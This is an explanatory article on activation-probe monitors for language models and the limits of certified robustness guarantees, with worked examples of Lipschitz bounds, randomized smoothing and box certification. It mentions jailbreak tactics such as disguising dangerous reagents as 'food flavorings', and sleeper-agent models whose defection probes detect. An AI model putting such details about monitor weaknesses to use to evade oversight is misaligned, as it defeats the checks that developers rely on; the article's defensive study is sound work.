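# What certified robustness can and cannot guarantee for monitors that read a model's activations

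## Activation monitors and the promise of a certificate

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads an AI language model's internal state while the model runs. It raises a flag when that state resembles the states that accompanied harmful requests or harmful behaviour in its training examples. Several AI developers now run such monitors on live traffic. People try to evade them, and the underlying models keep changing, so a good score on a test set is only limited evidence that a monitor will keep working. A robustness certificate provides a firmer guarantee, a mathematical proof that the monitor's verdict stays the same as long as its input changes by less than a stated amount. The proof's usefulness depends on what changes the input and by how much.

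### From activation to verdict

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that usually has thousands of entries. Each of the model's layers in turn computes an update and adds it to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. An activation, written h below, is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. Most probes read the residual stream. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read from a layer in the middle of the model.

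Nobody assigns meanings to the entries of h. Training leaves information in them all the same, and a simple classifier can often recover it. Such a classifier is a probe. A linear probe has a vector of weights w, one weight for each entry of h, and a single extra number b, the bias. It multiplies, adds up and outputs a score:

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then maps the score s to a value between 0 and 1. Adding a threshold τ turns the probe into a monitor, which flags the text if p is above τ and lets it pass otherwise.

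Suppose that activations had only two entries, with w = (3, 4) and b = −2. For the activation h = (1, 0.5) the score is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, which gives p ≈ 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5 the monitor flags it. (A threshold of 0.5 on p is the same as a threshold of 0 on s, so the verdict here is simply the sign of the score.)

To find w and b, developers run the model on texts labeled harmful or harmless, store the activations, and fit the probe so that its scores match the labels. This does not change the monitored model. A conversation has many tokens, so the monitor also needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest rule averages the scores over all tokens, while others take the highest score in any short window. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network of about 350,000 parameters, which keeps a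 memory of earlier tokens and outputs a new harm score at each token.

### Who runs these monitors

Low cost is a large part of the appeal of probes. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the whole conversation, which Kramár and colleagues note can double the running cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed. In Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Using both kinds of monitor may also help. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop abstract, reported that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, so each can catch some of what the other misses.

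Deployed systems mostly use the probe as a first filter. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use. A trained language-model classifier then checks whatever the probe flags, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. The design follows *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which combined linear probes with external classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

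OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Sol and Terra, the family's two larger models. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text streaming to the user while a separate check examines the content. Generation then stops or resumes. OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards for its later model Astra build on the same system. At Google, the work of Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini.

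All of these deployments look for misuse by a person, but probes can also look for trouble that starts in the model. In 2024 Anthropic's Alignment Science team tried linear probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave well until some trigger appeared and then to pursue a dangerous hidden goal. The probes predicted when a model was about to defect, and they could be built without knowing the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. The models were artificial, so we can infer little from them about the activations of a model that developed such a goal on its own. This second use matters for certificates because the model whose activations the probe reads may itself be the source of evasion.

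### Error rates

A monitor can fail by missing harmful text or by flagging harmless text. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold. For example, a probe might give four harmful prompts scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40, and five harmless prompts scores of 0.60, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

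| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.70 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

No row is best in itself. The choice depends on what a missed attack costs and what a blocked customer costs.

AUROC (AUC in some papers) summarizes the probe's performance without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The nine prompts form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful prompt has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

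AUROC measures only ranking, but a deployed monitor also has a threshold. If a change to the model halved every score in the example, the ranking would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.85. The highest harmful score would fall to 0.475, however, so a monitor with its threshold still at 0.50 would catch nothing.

Monitors need low false-positive rates because harmful requests are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 10,000 harmless requests and at most 100 harmful ones. For this reason, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, records recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5% as well as AUROC. Two-stage designs make sense for the same reason. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that more false alarms are acceptable from a first stage that only escalates requests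 than from one that refuses them outright. The complete system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in one month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Published figures are easy to misread because their units vary. Alfano and colleagues set their monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a deliberately difficult validation set. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data. A chunk is a single request, action or explanation within a conversation, so the two percentages have different units. OpenAI's card gives a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on hard cases, but those figures are for the whole layered system, not the activation classifiers alone.

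### Tests and certificates

All the numbers so far come from testing, in which someone collects cases, runs the monitor on them and counts the results. Testing can find failures but is poor at showing that there are none. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the arithmetic for a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so the system would almost always get the same test results as a perfect one.

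The problem is worse with an adversary, who does not sample at random. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, which no list of failed attacks can do. Anthropic's red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, made 198,000 attempts on the two-stage classifiers over more than 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works across many forbidden requests, which is strong evidence for testing to provide. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6, including activation classifiers, and found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. The two results are not directly comparable, because the systems differ and the institute had far more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would.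 But they show how much a failure to find jailbreaks depends on who the testers were and what they had to work with.

A certificate replaces the search with a proof that the classifier gives the same verdict on every input in a specified set, including inputs nobody has tried. In the two-entry example, the set might be every activation within a distance of 0.5 from h = (1, 0.5). The point (0.7, 0.1) lies at exactly that distance and scores 0.5, so the monitor still flags it. But the set contains infinitely many other points, and covering all of them requires an argument about the probe itself.

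A norm ball is the set of all points within a given distance r of a given point, and r is its radius. A norm is a measure of a vector's length, and there are several. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single entry. The step from (1, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.1) has ℓ₂ length 0.5 and ℓ∞ length 0.4, so a claim about "changes of at most 0.45" covers that step under the ℓ∞ norm but not under the ℓ₂ norm. The certified radius is the radius of the largest norm ball over which a given method can prove that the verdict stays the same.

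Choosing the set requires assumptions about what an adversary, or some other source of change, can alter. These assumptions make up the threat model, which Carlini and colleagues break into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The adversary's knowledge mostly doesn't matter for a certificate, because the proof covers every point in the set and so holds even against someone who knows w, b and τ exactly. This is an advantage over testing, where a cleverer attacker can always overturn an earlier result. But the guarantee then depends on describing the adversary's capabilities correctly. If the adversary can reach points outside the set, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover those points. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model can be important research but does not break the defence.

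They call the norm-ball threat model "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They defend work on it because it is precise enough to build on and because a system that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. This defence comes from research on images, where a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after a small enough change to the pixels. It is less obvious what a small change to activations preserves, because there is no picture to look at.

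### What can change under a monitor

One formula separates the possibilities. Write x for the prompt and θ for all the weights of the language model, and let φ_θ(x) be the activation that a model with those weights computes for that prompt. Let δ be anything that someone or something adds to the activation before the probe reads it. Then the score is

s = w·(φ_θ(x) + δ) + b

If the probe and its threshold stay fixed, the verdict can change because x changes, because δ changes or because θ changes.

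An ordinary user controls the prompt, x. Attackers on Anthropic's earlier classifiers, for instance, got the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings" and hid requests in pieces across a codebase. Innocent changes to the prompt matter too. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail to generalize to long ones. The user cannot directly set the entries of the activation, h. The model computes h from the prompt, and an edited prompt may produce an activation close to the original or far from it.

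**The activation, δ.** Here the activation vector changes while the prompt and weights stay fixed. In the mildest case, the serving software rounds each entry to the nearest hundredth just before the probe reads it. No entry then changes by more than 0.005, so a vector of 4,096 entries changes by at most 0.32 in ℓ₂ norm. A norm ball describes this threat model very well. Engineers and researchers also add vectors to the residual stream to steer a model's behaviour, and they know the length of each vector they add. Both operations require access to the system running the model, which a chat user does not have.

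Developers change the weights θ when they fine-tune a model, attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights that customizes the model) or train a successor. Each of these changes replaces φ_θ with a different function, so even an unchanged prompt may get a new activation. Duan asks whether a frozen probe, whose own weights and threshold stay fixed, remains accurate after such updates.

Certificates for probes usually hold the prompt and the weights fixed and let δ, a perturbation to the activation, range over a norm ball. This makes the proof manageable because it has to analyze only the probe, not the billions of weights in the model beneath it. A new prompt or a round of training also moves the activation, and the proof would also apply to that change if it were known to be smaller than the ball's radius. The size of the change depends on the language model, so a proof about the probe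 alone can't bound it.

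## Proofs about a fixed probe: Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing

### The exact radius of a linear probe

For a linear probe the proof takes only a few lines. Adding a perturbation δ to the activation h changes the score from w·h + b to w·h + b + w·δ, so the whole effect of δ is the single number w·δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of that number to ‖w‖‖δ‖, where ‖·‖ is the ℓ₂ norm. With the threshold at a score of 0, the verdict therefore stays the same whenever

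‖δ‖ < |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

The right-hand side is the certified radius, which is the distance from h to the decision boundary, the flat surface where the score is zero. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives this distance for any two-class linear classifier. The radius is exact, meaning that no proof can certify a larger one, because a slightly longer step directly against w changes the verdict.

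In the two-entry example, w = (3, 4) has length 5 and the score is 3, so the radius is 3/5 = 0.6. That covers the whole ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0.5). The point (0.7, 0.1) has the lowest score in that ball, because the step to it runs exactly against w.

In a larger example, activations have 4,096 entries and the probe has ‖w‖ = 2 and b = 0. A harmful prompt produces an activation of norm 50 and a score of 6. The radius is 6 / 2 = 3, or 6% of the activation's norm. The rounding error described earlier is at most 0.32, well within this radius.

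The score alone is a poor guide to the radius. Multiplying w by 10 raises the score to 60 and moves the probability even closer to 1, but the radius is still 3. The radius also depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 on the probability scale moves the cut-off from a score of 0 to about 2.2, which shrinks the radius for this flagged prompt to (6 − 2.2) / 2 = 1.9. The same change enlarges the radius of every prompt that scored below the old cut-off.

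The size of the change the monitor tolerates also depends on the norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change in each entry separately, the sum of the absolute values of the weights replaces ‖w‖. If all 4,096 weights have the same size, that sum is 128, and the monitor tolerates a change of about 0.047 in every entry at once.

All these radii describe the worst possible direction. In 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so a random perturbation of length 3 typically moves the score by only about 0.09. A random perturbation would need a length of about 190, almost four times the norm of the activation, to typically move the score by 6. If engineers know which vector a system will add, they don't need a certified radius, because w·δ gives the change in the score directly. That change is zero for a steering vector perpendicular to w, even one of length 40.

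### Margin divided by slope

Many probes are not linear. The MLP probes that Kramár and colleagues tested multiply the activation by a matrix, set negative entries to zero (ReLU), and may repeat these steps before producing a score. The decision boundary is then not flat, and the distance to it has no simple formula. But a limit on how steeply the score can change is enough for a proof.

That limit is the Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L × r. For a probe that outputs a single score, this means |f(h + δ) − f(h)| ≤ L‖δ‖, so the sign of the score can't change while

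‖δ‖ < |f(h)| / L

The numerator is the margin, the distance between the score and the cut-off. For a linear probe, L = ‖w‖. With several classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Both scores can move, so the denominator gets an extra factor that a monitor with one score doesn't need. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), bounds all the scores together and gets a factor of √2. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026) bounds each score separately and gets a factor of 2.

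The formula is valid for any correct upper bound on L, but a poorly chosen one can make the certified radius much smaller than the true one. Suppose someone certifies the linear probe above on its probability instead of its score. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the logistic function's Lipschitz constant as 1/4, so the constant for the probability is 2/4 = 0.5. The probability is 0.9975, which is 0.4975 above the threshold, so the certified radius is just under 1, although the true radius is still 3. The certified radius is smaller because the bound uses the logistic curve's steepest slope everywhere, while the curve is steep only near the threshold and almost flat at a score of 6.

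### Why the bound for a deeper probe is loose

If one function multiplies distances by at most 3 and a second by at most 2, applying them in turn multiplies distances by at most 6. Multiplying the constants of a probe's layers therefore gives an upper bound on L that is quick to compute. The constant for a matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and the constant for ReLU is 1, so the bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. *WARP* (2026), a method for repairing errors in transformer classifiers, uses a product of two spectral norms to certify a radius around each repaired internal representation.

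A probe with two hidden units shows how much the product can lose:

f(h) = 0.1 · ReLU(12h₁) + ReLU(1.6h₂) − 4

At h = (3, 4) the score is 3.6 + 6.4 − 4 = 6. While both units are active, the score rises by 1.2 for each unit of h₁ and by 1.6 for each unit of h₂, for a combined slope of √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. The slope is never steeper than that, so the radius is 6/2 = 3, as in the linear example. The product bound multiplies the first layer's maximum stretch, 12, by the second layer's norm, 1.005, and gives L ≤ 12.06. But no perturbation gets the full effect of both layers, because the first layer stretches only h₁ by a factor of 12, and the second layer then shrinks that quantity by a factor of 10.

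| Bound | Value for L | Certified radius at score 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual steepest slope | 2 | 3 |
| Product of spectral norms | 12.06 | 0.50 |
| Sum over hidden units | 2.8 | 2.14 |
| Product after rescaling the units | 2.26 | 2.65 |

The third row uses the kind of bound that Feng and colleagues use for a two-layer classifier. It multiplies the length of each hidden unit's incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weight and adds the results, giving 12 × 0.1 + 1.6 × 1 = 2.8. The last row reduces the length of the first unit's incoming weights from 12 to 1.2 and raises its outgoing weight from 0.1 to 1. The probe still computes the same function, but the product bound shrinks fivefold. The sum can be larger than the product because it adds the slopes of many units even if they respond to different directions. Both bounds are valid, so a developer can compute both and use the smaller.

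The gap tends to widen with depth because each additional layer can add to the mismatch. Exact verification avoids this problem by determining whether a counterexample exists. Brau and colleagues note that this task is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the computation required can grow very rapidly with network size. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit for exact methods at around 100,000 hidden activations. A probe with a few hundred hidden units is far below that limit, but a language model is far above it.

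Errors in the computation can also invalidate a certificate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) calls a certifier sound if it never certifies an input whose classification a permitted perturbation can flip, and vacuous if it certifies no input. Underestimating L is worse than using a loose bound, because it makes the certifier unsound, while a loose bound only pushes it towards being vacuous. The power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the norm and inflates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that approved 98.42% of a standard set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks could find adversarial examples within that distance. For a matrix as small as a probe's, a full singular value decomposition takes little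 compute and avoids the early-stopping error.

### Building the bound into the probe

A developer can fix L in advance instead of measuring it after training. If every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, the whole network does too, and the certified radius for a single score equals the score. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first adds a training penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves vector lengths, but the weights end up only approximately orthogonal. The second computes each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula whose output never stretches a vector. The third restricts the optimizer to orthogonal matrices.

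The tutorial compares two image classifiers on the same picture. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built from 1-Lipschitz layers had a certified radius of about 0.24. A 1-Lipschitz network can also have tiny margins, so its training must reward large ones to produce a useful radius.

These layers don't improve certification for a linear probe, which is already as certifiable as it can be. Dividing w and b by ‖w‖ makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its verdicts or radii. For non-linear probes, the layers replace a loose bound with a more useful one but limit what the probe can represent. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this limit can be severe for the ℓ∞ norm. On certain datasets with d yes-or-no inputs, including some whose labels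 follow an AND or OR rule, no standard 1-Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d), which is about 0.00012 for 4,096 inputs. A different kind of 1-Lipschitz function achieves 1/2. The theorem doesn't apply to ℓ₂ balls around real activations, but it shows that a small certificate may come from the architecture rather than from the data.

### Many tokens at once

So far the probe has read a single activation rather than a whole conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists five ways to combine the scores of many tokens: the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, and two kinds of weighted average. The certificate depends on which of these is used and on which perturbations the ball now contains.

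The mean of the token scores is still linear in the activations. If every token's activation can move by up to r, the mean score moves by at most ‖w‖r, so a mean score of 6 again gives a radius of 3 per token. If an adversary can alter only one token out of 100, the radius for that token is 300. If the ball limits the ℓ₂ length of all 100 changes stacked into one long vector, the radius is 30. All three certificates are correct for the same probe and text, so a published radius means little unless the paper also says which changes it covers.

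When a monitor takes the maximum score over all tokens, a perturbation can create a flag by raising a single token above the cut-off, but to remove one it must push every token that scores above the cut-off below it. A long harmless conversation may have an average score of −6 and a single token at −0.5, which limits its certified radius to 0.25. The longer the text, the more likely it is that some token comes this close. A recurrent monitor, like the one Alfano and colleagues built for cyber misuse, applies the same step at every token, so the bounds multiply. If the bound for one step is 1.1, the bound after 100 tokens is about 14,000.

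Attention probes are harder to certify. They compute a weighted average of token values v·h₁, v·h₂ and so on, and the weights also depend on the activations, through a second learned vector q. A perturbation can therefore change the score by shifting weight from one token to another. With two equally weighted tokens, the slope from this effect is a quarter of the difference between their values, so a difference of 400 gives a slope of 100. Since nothing limits the difference, no single Lipschitz constant works for all inputs unless q and v point along the same line.

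A local certificate is still possible. Suppose that v and q both have length 2, the score is 6, and the token values span a range of 12. The slope at that point is at most 2 + 2 × 12/2 = 14, where the first 2 comes from the values and the other 12 from the weights. The slope can increase slightly away from that point, as the range of values widens. The certified radius per token is about 0.4, compared with 3 for a mean-pooled linear probe with the same v.

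Kramár and colleagues replaced these weights with a maximum in their MultiMax probe, because attention diluted the signal when only a small part of a long text was harmful. The change also makes certification easier, because a sum of maxima has a global Lipschitz constant. That constant is at most the sum of the lengths of the probe's value vectors, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the layers before them.

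### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for any classifier, including an attention probe, without needing its Lipschitz constant. It builds a new classifier from the original's predictions on noisy inputs. Others proved weaker guarantees for this construction before Cohen and colleagues proved the one that is now standard. Their procedure applies to a probe as follows.

1. Copy the activation many times and add fresh Gaussian noise to each copy, with standard deviation σ in every entry.
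2. Run the probe on a small first batch of copies and see which verdict gets more votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies.
3. Run it on a second, much larger batch and count the votes for that verdict. They used 100,000.
4. Convert the count into a lower bound p on the true probability that a noisy copy gets this verdict. At 99.9% confidence, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 give p ≈ 0.989.
5. If p is above 1/2, certify the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29, so the radius is 2.29σ.

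The proof bounds how far a perturbation of a given length can lower the winning verdict's probability, given only that this probability starts at p. Moving the activation by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers with the same p, the one whose winning verdict loses the most probability has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). For every other classifier with the same p, the probability stays at least this high. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the actual classifier might be the worst one.

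If p(h) is the probability that the probe flags a noisy copy of h, then Φ⁻¹(p(h)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, whatever the original probe was. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p(h)) by 1/σ gives the smoothing radius. As in the Lipschitz method, the radius is a margin divided by a bound on the slope, but here the bound comes from the added noise.

### Smoothing a linear probe

The worst classifier in that proof is a linear one, and a linear probe therefore gains nothing. Noise changes its score by w·ε, where ε is the noise vector, and this is a normal random variable with standard deviation σ‖w‖. For a positive score s, the share of noisy copies that get a flag is Φ(s / (σ‖w‖)). Substituting this into the formula gives

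σΦ⁻¹(Φ(s / (σ‖w‖))) = s / ‖w‖

This is the distance to the boundary, which doesn't depend on σ. In the running example, σ = 1 gives a 99.87% vote and a radius of 1 × 3 = 3, while σ = 3 gives an 84.1% vote and a radius of 3 × 1 = 3. Cohen and colleagues also prove that a smoothed linear classifier gives the same verdict as the original at every point, so smoothing a linear probe changes neither the monitor nor its ideal certificate.

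In practice, smoothing makes the certificate slightly worse, because a finite vote gives only a lower bound on p. In the running example, a typical run with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies certifies about 2.92 instead of 3. With σ = 0.5, it certifies only 1.91, even though nearly every copy gets the same verdict.

### The sampling ceiling

The last figure comes from a limit on the radius that n votes can certify. Even if all n votes agree, the true probability p might be slightly below 1. The chance of n agreeing votes is pⁿ, and the 99.9% confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance equals 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/n). The largest certifiable radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

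| Unanimous votes | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 24 million | 5.00σ |

This applies even to a classifier that gives the same verdict everywhere and so has an infinite true radius. The number of samples matters less when the votes aren't close to unanimous. At 90% agreement, going from 100,000 votes to 1,000 lowers the radius from about 1.26σ to 1.11σ. This helps explain why *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) can argue for using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little loss.

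They need the saving because each of their votes takes a full run of a large model. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image with a medium-sized network. A probe's votes don't require rerunning the language model, because the noise is added after the model has computed the activation. For a linear probe with 4,096 weights, 100,000 votes take about 400 million multiplications, which a modern processor finishes in well under a second, though drawing the noise adds to this time.

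A larger σ increases the largest radius that can be certified, but the probe must then classify noisier inputs correctly. Certifying a radius of 3 with 100,000 votes requires a σ of at least 0.79. Noise of that size in each of 4,096 entries has a total length of about 50, as long as the activation itself. A linear probe can still work because only the noise along w affects its score. A non-linear probe trained only on clean activations may vote almost at random on such noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues train their classifiers on noisy examples.

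The certificate also applies only to the smoothed probe, so a company that deploys the original has proved nothing about its own monitor. The guarantee is statistical, and at 99.9% confidence, up to 1,000 of every million certificates could be wrong on average. A certificate from a correctly computed Lipschitz bound has no such failure rate.

### What distance the radius measures

Certifying a linear probe takes one division, and certifying a small non-linear probe takes a matrix decomposition or a batch of quick votes. Relating a distance between activations to anything outside the probe is harder. Feng and colleagues faced this problem with a classifier that identifies the spoken language from a speech recognizer's internal features. Their certificate gives a radius around those features. To turn it into a radius for the audio, they would divide by the Lipschitz constant of the network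 that computes the features. They treat the result as a conservative diagnostic at best, because the available bounds for deep transformers can be extremely pessimistic.

A rough calculation shows why. Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input, so if the added part has Lipschitz constant 1, the bound for the block is 1 + 1 = 2. Thirty such blocks give 2³⁰, or about a billion, and a radius of 3 at the probe becomes about 0.000000003 at the model's input. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the added part has a small, finite constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard attention layer has no finite global constant. Local constants exist if the inputs are bounded, but they can grow with the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) bounds this growth by the square root of the number of tokens, up to a constant factor.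 It measured growth closer to the fourth root on real text in two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, but also constructed inputs that reached the square-root rate. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the fourth-root and square-root rates give factors of about 10 and 100 per layer, again up to a constant.

Editing a prompt changes the model's input in discrete jumps, and the size of each jump depends on which token replaces which. Brau and colleagues mention certificates for text classifiers in which the radius is the number of changed characters or tokens. Such a proof has to analyze the whole path from text to verdict, while the probe's certificate begins at the activation.

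## Certificates computed on real activation classifiers

A certificate can cover a set of any shape, not only a norm ball. Researchers have computed guarantees for trained classifiers using boxes, intervals and fitted probability distributions, and how useful a guarantee is depends heavily on that choice.

### A guarantee of silence

The earliest work came from research on self-driving cars. A car's vision network is reliable only on scenes similar to its training images, so engineers wanted a warning when a scene was unfamiliar. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) ran the training images through the trained network again and recorded which neurons in a layer near the output were on (above zero) or off. The monitor warned about any new image whose on-off pattern was not in the record. On handwritten digits, it warned about 7.66% of the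 validation images, although the network misclassified only 1.19%. Accepting patterns that differed from a recorded one in up to two neurons cut the warnings to 0.6% of the images, almost a third of which the network had misclassified.

False alarms were still a problem on a laboratory race track, where slight changes in daylight could make a familiar scene look new. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, therefore recorded a range of values per neuron for each training image instead of a single value. For each monitored neuron, the method computes an interval that must contain the neuron's value for every input whose entries all lie within Δ of the training image's, and it adds the whole interval to the record. In the on-off version, a neuron whose interval crosses the cut-off counts as both on and off.

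Interval bound propagation computes these intervals one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Then 2a lies between 1.8 and 2.2, −3b lies between −1.8 and −1.2, and the neuron's value lies between 1.0 and 2.0. That interval becomes an input to the next layer.

Cheng proves that the resulting monitor never warns about an input within Δ of a training example. In the laboratory test, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before. But the theorem only guarantees the absence of certain warnings, so a monitor that never warned about anything would satisfy it. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms issued few warnings of any kind. Here, looser bounds widen the intervals and enlarge the record, which leaves the guarantee intact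 but makes the monitor miss more. A misuse monitor needs the opposite guarantee, that harmful text always raises a flag.

### Boxes around harmful activations

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove a guarantee of that kind. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful text. Each classifier ends in a classification head, a linear layer that reads the last hidden state at one token and outputs a score, just as a linear probe does. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting activations. If every point in the box scores above the threshold, the classifier will flag every text whose activation falls inside it.

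A linear score is lowest at one of the box's corners. To find that corner, take the lower limit of each entry with a positive weight and the upper limit of each entry with a negative weight. With lower limits l and upper limits u, the lowest score is

s_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

This is exact and takes a single pass over the entries.

With w = (3, 4) and b = −2 as before, two harmful texts might produce the activations (0.5, 0.9) and (1.5, 0.1). They score 3.1 and 2.9, well above the cut-off of 0. The smallest upright box around them runs from 0.5 to 1.5 in the first entry and from 0.1 to 0.9 in the second. Its worst corner, (0.5, 0.1), scores −0.1, so the box fails although neither text is near that corner. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to line up with the data. Here the rotated box shrinks to the line segment between the two activations, where the lowest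 score is 2.9.

Even with rotation, every configuration of boxes tested contained a counterexample for all three classifiers, including configurations with a separate box around each cluster of activations.

In thousands of dimensions, a counterexample in a box is weak evidence about the classifier, because the worst corner combines the least favourable value in every direction. Suppose activations follow independent normal distributions with the same spread along 4,096 directions, and the head weights all directions equally. The lowest-scoring of 10,000 texts would typically lie about 3.9 standard deviations below the average score, while the worst corner of the box would lie about 250 standard deviations below it.

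An ordinary test was more informative. For all three classifiers, some of the 10,000 toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070 on the probability scale, far below the threshold. The box around all 10,000 activations contains these misses, so it could not be certified. These texts also scored below a lower threshold that Kezins and colleagues had chosen to catch all 100 toxic texts in a separate test set. That lower threshold already flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts for BERT and 83 of 100 for GPT-2.

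A certified box is also of little use if new harmful activations fall outside it. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 toxic texts and tested them on 100 others. A single box captured 83% of the new activations for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama, and clustering raised Llama's figure to at most 28%. Yet Llama's classifier was the best of the three, with an AUROC of 0.9937. AUROC depends only on the score, which measures position along one direction in activation space, so a new activation can have a high score and still fall outside the box in another direction.

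The number of dimensions could explain much of the low figure, which Kezins and colleagues attribute to a larger model's more dispersed representation of harm. In any one dimension, a new value falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones with probability 2/9,901. If the dimensions were independent, a new activation would stay within every range about 86% of the time with 768 dimensions, the usual size for BERT and the smallest GPT-2, but only about 44% of the time with Llama's 4,096.

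### Coverage of a fitted distribution

Kezins and colleagues also described the toxic activations with Gaussian mixtures, which are combinations of bell-shaped clouds. A linear head turns a Gaussian cloud of activations into a normal distribution of scores, so a formula gives the share of the cloud above the threshold. For example, if a cloud is centred on (1, 0.5) and has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each entry, then with the same w and b, the scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.6 × 5 = 3. The share above 0 is Φ(1), or 84%.

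| Classifier | AUROC | Toxic test texts flagged | Mixture coverage | Coverage at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 86% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

(Llama's two thresholds are the same.)

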